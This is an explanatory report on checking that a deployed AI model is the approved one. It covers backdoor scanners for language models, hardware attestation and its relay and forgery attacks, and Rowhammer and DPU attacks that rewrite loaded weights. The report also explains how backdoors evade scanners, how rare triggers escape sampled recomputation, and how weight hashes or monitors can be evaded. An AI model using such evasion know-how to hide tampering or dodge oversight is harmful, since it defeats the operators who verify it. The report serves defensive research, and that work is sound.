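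Two scanners from 2025 did worse on the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output from the model's word probabilities. ICLScan plants harmless dummy backdoors in the prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model accepts them more readily. On 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, BAIT detected 92%, ICLScan 33% and the new scanner all of them. On six smaller models, the rates were 43% for BAIT, zero for ICLScan and 67% for the new scanner. The developers of the new scanner ran this comparison, so the older scanners may do better when their own developers run them.

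The Microsoft scanner works best when a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who access a model over the internet cannot use it. It would probably miss Lazarus too, because an edit made without poisoned training examples leaves none for the model to repeat.

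Triggers based on meaning are even harder to recover. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to recover triggers such as the year being 2028. The attempts succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that produced phrases close to the real trigger of one backdoored model, including "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. Such phrases would give an investigator a useful lead, but not proof that the model was malicious.

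A scan can also miss a backdoor if it runs too early. In the BadBone attack on image-recognition models, the backdoor stays inactive until a customer adapts the model to a new task. Two established scanners rated all six poisoned models clean, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026). A company that adapts a model should therefore scan both the downloaded and adapted versions.

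Some checks analyze the model's answers during use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms for a method that compares the meaning of a model's answers with a normal baseline, but the test covered only one backdoored model.

### Scanners that look at the weights

Other scanners look for unusual patterns in the model's weights. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested both approaches for several years in its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, found that examining weights was fast and worked best on small models, but became much less effective on large ones. Working backwards to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach. The programme also found "natural" trojans, flaws that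 a model picks up by accident from its training data and that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. A scanner can therefore detect a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem.

Leading AI models can now do some of this inspection. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 two hours each with 114 models altered by Lazarus and 103 unaltered ones, one at a time and without the original weights. Astra flagged 73% of the altered models and gave no verdict on the rest, but it also gave no verdict on 99% of the unaltered ones. Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 93% of the unaltered models and flagged 56% of the altered ones, but it wrongly cleared 41% of the altered ones. A company that accepted every model Opus cleared would have let in 47 backdoored models.

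A purpose-built detector did better. It measured five features of the neurons in one layer, and it flagged 32 of 35 altered test models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the altered models were versions of the same three originals, edited by the same technique, and the detector was trained on other versions of those originals. Its success rate on an unfamiliar edit could be far lower.

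Even at these rates, scanning a public site would produce mostly false alarms. If one in a thousand of Hugging Face's roughly three million models had such a backdoor, the detector would flag about 2,700 of them, along with some 290,000 clean models. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be malicious.

Tanveer's scanner, which combines weight analysis with a search for triggers, has an extreme form of this problem. It classified four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also marked all 17 clean models as suspicious. Tanveer presents it as a way to gather evidence about a doubtful model, not as a test for admitting clean ones.

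Detection is much more reliable when the checker has the original weights, according to Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). He adds that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. Legitimate retraining or rounding changes most weights a little, whereas Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. The robot's manufacturer could therefore compare its rounded model with the developer's original, even though their hashes will never match. This comparison fails if somebody planted the backdoor during the original training, because the original contains it too.

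Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what a model can do as well as inspecting it. An operator can keep passwords and critical systems out of its reach, log every command it issues, and require a person to approve those with serious consequences. A backdoor that every scanner missed could then trigger only actions that the model is ordinarily permitted to take or that a person approves.

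## Making a running machine prove what it has loaded

A signature check can't be trusted if the computer running it is compromised, because that computer can falsely report success. With attestation, a protected part of the server that the intruder does not control records what the server loads and signs the record, and a separate computer decides whether to accept it. Customers who use a model over the internet can ask for the same evidence.

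### Recording each component before it runs

The record of what a machine has loaded has to begin before the operating system starts, because firmware running underneath could falsify anything written later. In a measured boot, each component hashes the next one before starting it, from the root of trust to the firmware and on up to the program that serves the model.

Each hash, or measurement, goes into a register inside the protected hardware. Software cannot write to this register directly. It can only submit a measurement, and the hardware then computes

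new value = H(old value, measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, applied to the two values joined end to end. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts, and then the root of trust runs first again.

Suppose a server loads firmware, then the GPU driver, then the serving program. Real hashes are too long for a readable example, so this one replaces H with a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The approved components have measurements of 120, 345 and 678, in that order. An intruder has altered the driver, which changes its measurement to 346.

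| Step | Measurement | Register with the approved driver | Register with the altered driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | none | 000 | 000 |
| Firmware | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Driver | 345, or 346 if altered | 185 | 186 |
| Serving program | 678 | 973 | 980 |

The firmware measured the driver before starting it, so the altered driver could not prevent the resulting value of 186. Once running, the driver can interfere with everything that follows, including the measurement of the serving program. But it can only add to the register, so it cannot reset the register to 120 and repeat the step with the approved driver's measurement.

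Under the toy rule, the driver could still produce the expected result by submitting 671 instead of 678, because 7 × 186 + 671 = 1,973, which ends in 973. With a real hash function, the intruder could not calculate the needed measurement this way and would have to try measurements until one gave the right result. For a 256-bit hash, that would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

The server also keeps an ordinary log of every measurement. An intruder can edit the log, but recomputing the register from an edited log will give the wrong value. If the log reproduces the register's value, a verifier can use it to identify which component changed, which is impossible from the register alone.

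Measured boot records the components a server starts but doesn't block any of them. Secure boot, a separate feature that many servers also have, blocks components without a valid signature, but it may well allow an old signed version with a known flaw. Checking the measurement reveals which version the server started.

### Releasing a key only on a match

Suppose the company encrypts its weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate computer, the verifier. When a server starts and asks for the key, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. The server's protected hardware puts the nonce and the register values into a report and signs it with a key that the chip's maker has certified. An intruder who recorded a good report last week cannot reuse it, because it contains last week's nonce.

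The verifier follows the certificates up to the maker's root certificate, confirms that the maker has not revoked any of them, and checks the signature and the nonce. It then compares the registers with its reference values. If they all match, it sends the key. In the toy example, the server with the altered driver reports 980 where the verifier expects 973, so it gets no key and cannot decrypt its terabyte of weights.

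The comparison is effective because a machine that fails it does not get the key. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the standards for this hardware, warns that a verifier does nothing for security if it only files its results where nobody reads them.

The key can be kept on the machine itself instead of on another computer. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of attestation on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, compares the two arrangements. With an external key service, the company running the server can cut it off at any time by refusing the key, but a network failure can keep an untampered server from starting. In the other arrangement, the server seals the key to its own registers, and a security component releases it only when the registers hold the approved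 values. This works offline, but nobody can revoke the key from outside. The external service suits the rack. The robot is often offline, so it needs the sealed key, and the manufacturer has to reseal it whenever a legitimate update changes the registers.

On an ordinary server, the measurements have to cover everything from the BIOS upwards, and an administrator can still read or change the memory afterwards. Confidential computing reduces what has to be measured. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, run the workload in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the server's own operating system and administrators. The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts. An Intel report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial firmware, four registers of the kind described above, and a 64-byte field that the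 virtual machine can fill with any data, usually the nonce.

An altered program can still report the approved program's name. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which proposes a way to run customers' private adapters, the verifier uses the name only to look up the expected measurements. The altered program cannot reproduce those measurements, and neither can the approved program if it is started with the wrong settings.

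### When the GPU has to report as well

A GPU server needs at least two reports, because the processor's report covers the confidential virtual machine, but the model's computation runs on GPUs with their own firmware, memory and signing keys. NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, without publishing much of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025) reconstructed it by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and comparing them with the company's patents.

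NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret in the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign its reports. A checking program inside the confidential virtual machine collects the GPU's certificates and traces them to NVIDIA's root certificate. The program uses its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

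The checking program then requests the GPU's signed report, which holds 64 measurements and identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions and compares each measurement with the values those files allow. The GPU fails the check if any measurement doesn't match. Otherwise, the user can set it to accept work.

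However, as CENSUS points out, the GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU but not the driver itself, which runs on the main processor. A malicious driver could interfere with the setup of the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU. In the toy example, the telltale 346 would go into the processor's register and would not appear in the GPU's report. Somebody therefore has to check both the processor's report and the GPU's, and make sure that they describe the same server.

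CENSUS tried this in April 2025 on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100s. Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU reports together did not yet work there, so CENSUS linked them manually. The client sent a nonce to the confidential virtual machine, which generated a new key pair and certificate and placed the nonce and a hash of the certificate in its Intel report. After checking that report, the client opened an encrypted connection, confirmed that the server was using the same certificate, and requested the GPU's results over that connection. It uploaded its workload only after checking those results with NVIDIA's attestation service.

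The weak point of this arrangement is that the GPU's report identifies the GPU but not the server it is in. The client relies on the confidential virtual machine to collect the report from the GPU that machine is using. If the processor's report is false, the GPU's report could come from a different computer.

Traffic between the processor and GPU crosses a connection that the server's operator can tap, so the GPU and its driver agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect the traffic. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of the driver's commands were encrypted but most of the bookkeeping around them was not. A compromised host could alter that bookkeeping and so might reorder, repeat or drop commands. In principle, an attacker could use this to disturb a model without altering any measured component.

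The researchers also read every GPU control register that the host can address. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 registers returned nonzero values, and NVIDIA has not published what those registers do. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and concluded that the scheme secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". They tested one GPU at a time, with drivers older than the one on the company's rack, so they could not examine how a 72-GPU machine protects traffic between its GPUs.

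### Apple's phones as verifiers

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a large consumer service announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for the customer's own phone or computer. That device acts as the verifier. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request with the public keys of particular servers, choosing only servers whose attested measurements match a software release in a public log. If an administrator altered the software on one server, its measurements would match no release in the log, so devices would not encrypt requests for it. The altered server also could not read requests encrypted for other servers.

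The log also limits what Apple can do. In the company's own rack, whoever maintains the reference values could quietly add a malicious version for one server and remove it a week later. Apple's log, like Sigstore's, is append-only, so a malicious release would leave a permanent public entry. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or when the related software updates are available, whichever is earlier. A bad release could therefore run for some weeks before outsiders could examine it.

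Apple also removed many of the ways to change a server after it has started. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which administrators usually use to type commands into a distant machine. Only code on a list that Apple has signed for that particular server can run, and nobody can change the list until the server restarts.

Apple assumed that a sophisticated attacker might physically subvert a few servers even though it inspects them before installation, so it made such an attack hard to aim at a particular user. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers. An attacker with one compromised server could read a small share of requests but could not choose whose.

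In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it does not own the hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors running TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. Someone who could forge Intel's reports would therefore also have to defeat another company's hardware. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, and it also measures and publishes the software outside the confidential virtual machine. It introduced these protections in stages during a summer preview.

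### What a matching report leaves open

A match shows only that the machine loaded what was on the approved list, so it can't reveal a mistake in the list. CENSUS tried to work out the reference values for its Google servers independently. It rebuilt the Intel program that signs the reports and got the published hash, and it correctly predicted the value of the register that depended on its own operating system image. But Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machines, and Google published no source code for the virtual machines' firmware. For these two, a customer could confirm only that the hash was the one the vendor had approved.

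Approved software can also contain flaws. Intel has issued updates for vulnerabilities in the TDX module that could let a privileged intruder obtain protected information, so a verifier that still accepts the old version is accepting software with known vulnerabilities. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to an audit or public inspection, and suggests that each vendor undergo one thorough audit that all cloud customers can rely on.

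The registers also describe the software only as it was when loaded. If an intruder exploits a bug in the serving program an hour later, the next report will carry a new nonce but the same approved measurements. The registers don't cover weights that the program reads from disk after start-up, unless the program is designed to measure them too.

### The right machine at the other end

A genuine report from an approved server does little for a customer who is connected to a different server. An attacker could pass the customer's nonce to an approved server, collect its report and present it as the attacker's own. The usual defence ties the report to the connection. In the scheme for private adapters, the server includes in its report a value derived from its connection's public key, and the customer checks that value against the key their connection is using. A forwarded report fails this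 check because its value comes from the approved server's key.

Many services attempt this within TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When a TLS connection opens, the two sides agree on keys and the server normally presents a certificate bearing its name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two designs that replace this certificate with attestation evidence. The client then learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server unnoticed.

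In a relay attack, a client accepts an attestation report from one machine while connected to another. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of tying a report to a TLS handshake and found a relay attack on all seven. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The researchers recommend sending the report after the handshake and tying it to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share, which a relaying attacker does not have.

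The developers of several affected products have accepted the finding. Sardar and colleagues first notified a vendor in October 2025, and the flaw received a public identifier and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. In September, Privasys, which makes confidential computing software, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service were still vulnerable that month, according to the researchers' analysis. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies the Meta service as WhatsApp's Private Processing system.

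Researchers disagree about how easy the attack is to carry out. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker facing one of the better designs must first obtain a private key from inside the protected machine, which in practice takes physical access. Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can also be exposed without physical access, such as when a machine generates them from poor random numbers. They point to AMD processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though they do not claim that this flaw has broken any particular attested connection. Since the fix requires only a software change, operators have little reason to wait for the dispute to be settled.

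For services whose software is hard to change, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes adding attestation from outside the application. The design ties each report to the one-time public value that the server sends in its handshake, and issues reports only for connections the protected machine is handling itself. Sardar and colleagues argue that tying a report to a connection without a shared secret cannot prevent relaying, so this design has to rely on the restriction to local connections.

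### Forged reports and the argument over physical access

Every report depends on the root of trust and the company that makes it. CENSUS notes that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's reports and so could in principle sign a false one, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. Outside researchers have also produced false reports in several projects since 2025.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2025) used physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 to sign false reports for Intel machines that passed as fully up to date. They also presented an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from a different computer as their own. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) made Intel's hardware issue a valid report for a virtual machine that was not the approved one, using control of the server's software and one brief visit to fit a device whose parts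 cost $159. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (*Fabricked*, 2026) had no physical access, but by controlling a server's software and firmware they read and changed the protected memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forged those machines' reports.

AMD treated the software attack as a defect in its product. It already promises security even when the cloud provider, which controls the server's firmware, is hostile. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the researchers told AMD in August 2025, and AMD published fixes for three generations of processors in April 2026. Customers can then refuse reports from machines without the fix. AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version, which should stop an unpatched machine from passing as a patched one. However, XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later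 software-only attack that again forges AMD reports.

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat model, SecurityWeek reports, and they said the same about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position. In a fuller explanation, Intel says it disclosed in 2021 that, against somebody with physical access, its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no protection against altered or outdated data. Intel did not plan to register the earlier physical attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and TEE.fail has no entry there either, so an operator who judges a server's safety by that catalogue will miss these attacks.

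The limit has an engineering reason. Intel's earlier design for personal computers gave stronger protection, but for only 512 megabytes of memory, which is too little for a large model. Its server processors protect up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues say the encryption was weakened to make that increase possible. The vendors can also fairly say that data centres have guards, locks and cameras, and that an attacker who gets past them can do a great deal of damage without forging a report.

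The researchers answer that confidential computing is meant to protect customers from the cloud provider itself, and the provider has physical access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list threats from technicians and contractors with access to the racks, devices installed while a server is in transit, and governments that compel a provider to grant access. Chuang and colleagues add that many services use the technology so that their users need not trust the operator. Some of these services let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation.

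Whether the vendors' limit is reasonable depends on who is relying on the report. For a company that owns its rack and guards the room, attestation still works well against remote intruders and against administrators without access to the hardware. For a customer renting servers, it shows what is running only if the provider's staff, and everyone who handled the servers before them, are honest. That is a serious gap for detecting tampering, because a physical implant of this kind would go unmeasured and could also make every other measurement on the server worthless.

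### Showing whose machine it is

A simple software patch cannot stop the physical attacks, because the weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the encryption engine in existing processors. For its newer processors, Intel recommends an optional integrity mode that gives extra protection against some physical attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would prevent their attack from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine.

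The more practical defence for now is to accept reports only from machines in places that the customer trusts, but a standard report does not show where a machine is. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), all of Intel, acknowledge that attestation alone cannot show a customer whether the machine belongs to the cloud provider that claims to host the workload. They propose adding a statement, signed by or for the owner, that links the processor's unique identity number to the owner's name.

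Several schemes do something similar. Sakurai compares them as follows, though as the designer of TEE Anchor, one of the competitors.

| Scheme | Who confirms where the machine belongs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD, through a special signing key | AMD only, and apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's POE | The machine's owner, in a signed statement | Intel only |
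| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security component | Adds 300 to 550 milliseconds, and that component's own weaknesses |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations that keep a joint register of processors and their locations | Costly checks, including physical witnessing, and a majority vote for each addition |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, with a certificate for each processor it manages | A prototype, tested for Arm processors only in emulation |

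These schemes defeat a forger who produces reports on a machine at home. The signing key stolen in an attack like TEE.fail has a certificate from Intel that names the processor it came from. The forged report can therefore be traced to the forger's own processor, which is not on the provider's list. In Sakurai's tests, TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each verification.

Lists of the processors an organisation owns do much less against an insider. If a technician fits a device to a server inside the trusted data centre, the processor's identity is still on the list and the check passes. Sakurai excludes both this case and hardware compromised before delivery, leaving them to the organisation's own security and purchasing. The lists can also go out of date. Intel's software for creating ownership statements makes them valid for five years by default, and Bronk and colleagues recommend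 shorter periods. If a provider sold a server after two years, the buyer could present it as the provider's for another three, unless customers learned of the sale some other way. TEE Anchor lets an organisation publish a list of certificates it has withdrawn.

Apple's requirement for two independent roots of trust protects better against insiders, because a device that defeats Intel's processor does not automatically defeat Google's security chip. Few other operators control enough of the system to require this. Apple's hardware ledger serves the same purpose as the ownership lists. Apple also limits each server to a small share of anonymous requests, which reduces what a successful insider would gain.

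A list of trusted locations does little to protect the robot, because it works among strangers, so its protection has to be built into the device. In November 2026 AMD announced versions of some of its chips for such equipment with a layer of sensors bonded to the back of the silicon. The layer detects physical attacks, and the chip won't start if someone removes it. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD had told customers only two months earlier that physical probing of an older family of chips was "outside the threat model" and that those at high risk should consider protective enclosures. The first samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that the chips will be tamper-resistant but not tamper-proof.

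## Checking that the running model is still the approved one

After a server has passed attestation, an attacker can still alter the weights in its GPUs' memory without changing the signed files or the start-up measurements.

### How a loaded model can change

Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of tightly packed cells. When a program reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the rows beside it and flip some of their bits. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary server memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it also works on a GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. The attacker only needs permission to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, without administrator rights or physical access. Customers of some cloud services have that permission.

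The attack flipped eight bits. According to iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack*, a single flip in the right place cut the accuracy of image classifiers from about 80% to under 0.5%. The place matters because some bits affect a number's value far more than others. In the common 16-bit format, five bits set the number's scale. If the highest of those five flips, a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and dominates everything the model computes from it.

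Users would quickly notice damage this crude, but a more careful attacker could choose a bit whose effect is narrow. BitDegree's *'Oneflip' Attack Alters Artificial Intelligence Behavior Without a Trace* describes work at George Mason University in which flipping one bit changed a model's behaviour while leaving most of its functions intact.

In 2026 several teams used flipped bits in GPU memory to take over the whole server. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two of the attacks work only if the server's IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory an attached device can reach. A third team's attack, GPUBreach, worked with the IOMMU on. An intruder who controls the server could rewrite any of the model's weights.

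Eclypsium, a hardware-security company in Portland, Oregon, demonstrated a different attack in October 2026. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, its researchers remotely altered the weights of a model running on an NVIDIA platform. The model then gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and nothing alerted the user.

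The attacker has to be on a network that can reach either the server's management controller or its data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles networking and security work for the server. Certain security settings also have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and rewrite the server's memory. Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, had already described bypassing secure boot on an NVIDIA DPU and attacking the server's memory from there in *bootkit in front of a bootkit*.

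NVIDIA replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts CNN consulted, agreed that the method is fundamentally the same as other attacks in which a device reads or writes memory directly, but saw no reason to doubt the findings. The attack is new mainly in what it changed. Operators need to know whether the protections are on, and Eclypsium says their effectiveness depends on how they are configured and used.

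### Checks on the machine itself

NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory (ECC) as the main defence against Rowhammer. ECC stores extra bits with each small group of data. On the Toronto team's GPUs it apparently adds one byte to every 16, which lets the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three or more flipped bits can go undetected, or the hardware may "correct" them to another wrong value. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slows the GPU by 3% to 10%, and the team found that many organisations leave it off for that reason.

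ECC is a weaker defence than it looked in 2025. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models with ECC off, compared with about 16 in the original attack. In the small part of memory they tested, they found 387 groups with two flipped bits and two groups with three. With ECC on, they caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour, and each error disabled the GPU until someone reset it. They also took over the server with ECC on, in two ways. One used three flips that ECC did not detect. The other used double flips that ECC did detect, and it worked because the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds before shutting down.

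The company's rack is probably not exposed to this attack. Its GPUs use HBM memory, and Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the HBM cards they tested, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. The researchers expect later work to extend the attacks, as happened with server memory.

ECC also helps with detection, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects. A sudden rise suggests that somebody is hammering the memory, or that it is failing. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it never records errors that the hardware misses. The software that reports the counts needs protecting too. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that in 2026 the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers where NVIDIA's monitoring tool was open to the internet. A flaw let anybody who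 could reach the tool crash it, which would have left operators without its monitoring data. NVIDIA has released a fix.

Rehashing the weights in memory would reveal any flipped bit that is still there, including one that ECC missed. The company could hash each GPU's share of the weights just after a verified load and keep the results as reference values. The hashes in the signed manifest are little use for this, because the serving code divides the weights among the GPUs and may rearrange them. Each of the 72 GPUs would hold about 14 gigabytes of the one-terabyte model. Hashing that share at 2 gigabytes per second would take seven seconds, so an hourly check would take about 0.2% of each GPU's time.

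An attacker could evade an hourly check by quickly restoring the original weights. If the altered weights are in place for only 30 seconds, a check at a random moment in the hour has less than a 1% chance of catching them. An attacker who controls the server's software could also return the expected hashes. The check is also limited to data that should stay constant. A model's working memory changes with every request, so there is no reference hash to compare it with.

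Hardware monitors instead track how the model behaves as it runs. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes counters inside the AI chip that record statistics for each layer of the model, such as the share of outputs close to zero. A small classifier on the chip compares these statistics with the usual pattern. In tests with deliberately flipped bits, the classifier was up to 98% accurate on image models and between 74% and 95% accurate on language models. The monitor would add less than 4% to the chip's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to response times.

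These figures come from a chip design, so operators cannot use the monitor today. A monitor that checked once a minute and wrongly flagged an unaltered model in 5% of checks would raise 72 false alarms a day. That would be tolerable if each alarm only started a seven-second hash of the weights, but not if it stopped the service.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses counters built into NVIDIA GPUs to check for tampering. These counters record events such as instructions executed and memory reads. The researchers recorded a trusted run, with markers before and after each program the GPU executed, then compared later runs with it piece by piece. In controlled tests against four kinds of attack, including Rowhammer, the method caught up to 100% of attacks, with a false alarm rate as low as zero. It assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the counters. Operators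 often disable access to the counters because they can leak information about other customers' work, so the researchers also designed a hardware version, which slows programs by 4.6% on average.

ShadowScope would probably not detect a weight that had already changed, because a model performs the same operations whether or not the weight is correct. It is better suited to detecting the attack as it happens, or a program that has started to run the wrong code.

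### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An operator who keeps a log of requests can rerun some of them on a separate machine with the approved weights and compare the answers. This tests the weights, tokenizer, system prompt, settings and code together, however the attacker changed them.

The log has to contain the seed as well as the question and answer. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and the seed is the starting value that determines the random numbers it uses. *DiFR*, a method published in 2025, repeats the computation with the same seed, which leaves a dishonest provider with "almost no degrees of freedom". Customers of hosting companies can already do a simple version with open-weight models, which anybody can download. They set the randomness to zero, send some questions, and replay them on a copy they trust. *DiFR* includes a small trial of this on companies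 that host Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Even with the same seed, runs of the approved model can differ slightly, because computers round after each step and the result depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting from the left, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, adds 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many requests it processes together. The rounding differences usually don't change the answer, but if two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

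If a checker allows for such differences, an attacker could hide tampering within them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the differences disappear if the operator records the number of requests in each batch and the hardware and software in use. Any mismatch then counts as a failure. The paper also describes software that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the exact output of four NVIDIA GPU models by imitating each rounding step. This would be slow for a large AI model, but the checker would not need a second GPU, which might have the same flaw or implant as the first.

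An attacker who compromises the checking machine can make every answer appear to match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses recomputation to catch stolen weights leaving a data centre inside a model's answers. To protect the checking machine, it recommends simple code, close monitoring of code changes, and a root of trust separate from the main server's. The machine doesn't need to be fast, because it recomputes only a small sample. The paper also suggests using several checking machines, each run by a different team.

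How many answers to repeat follows from a short calculation. If a fraction p of the answers are altered and the company recomputes n of them at random, the chance of missing every altered one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer, the chance of missing them all has to fall to 0.05. The number of answers to recompute, n, is then about 3 divided by p, the fraction altered. That is about 3,000 if 0.1% of answers are altered and about 300 if 1% are. This rule follows from the bound e^(−np), which Liu and Tsai also use, because e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%. If the company's model gives a million answers a day, recomputing 3,000 adds about 0.3% to its workload.

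This calculation holds only if one mismatch is enough to raise the alarm. If 1% of honest answers also failed to match, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 mismatches from honest answers and three from tampering, and nobody could tell them apart by counting. Recording the batch sizes is therefore worthwhile.

The company should choose which requests to repeat at random, after the answers have gone out. An intruder who knew the choice in advance could send those requests to the approved model and the rest to the altered one. A separate machine should also keep a hash of each log entry, so that the intruder can't rewrite the log without being detected.

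### Why a rare trigger escapes

Suppose an intruder alters the weights so that the model misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in ten of the day's million requests. A sample of 3,000 requests has about a 3% chance of including any of the ten. The company would need to sample for roughly 100 days to have a 95% chance of catching one, and an attacker who used the phrase on a single day would probably go undetected. To have the same 95% chance within one day, the company would have to recompute about a quarter of its output.

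Choosing the sample by risk would help. The company could recompute every answer that leads to a payment, gives access to a password or issues a command on another system, and only a few of the rest. The phrase would then no longer help the attacker avoid detection in these high-risk answers.

Recomputing sampled answers cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved weights, however large the sample, because the checking machine has the same backdoor and will give the same malicious answer. Hashing cannot find such a backdoor either, but it is much better than sampling at finding one added later, since the altered weights are in memory whether or not anyone uses the trigger phrase.

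### Recomputation without a trusted chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a full inspection system based on recomputation. The system is meant for an agreement under which rival states, such as the United States and China, may run only approved models. Neither state would accept the other's word or attestation from a chip that the other might have corrupted. Cankaya argues that nobody can yet prove an advanced chip free of supply-chain attacks.

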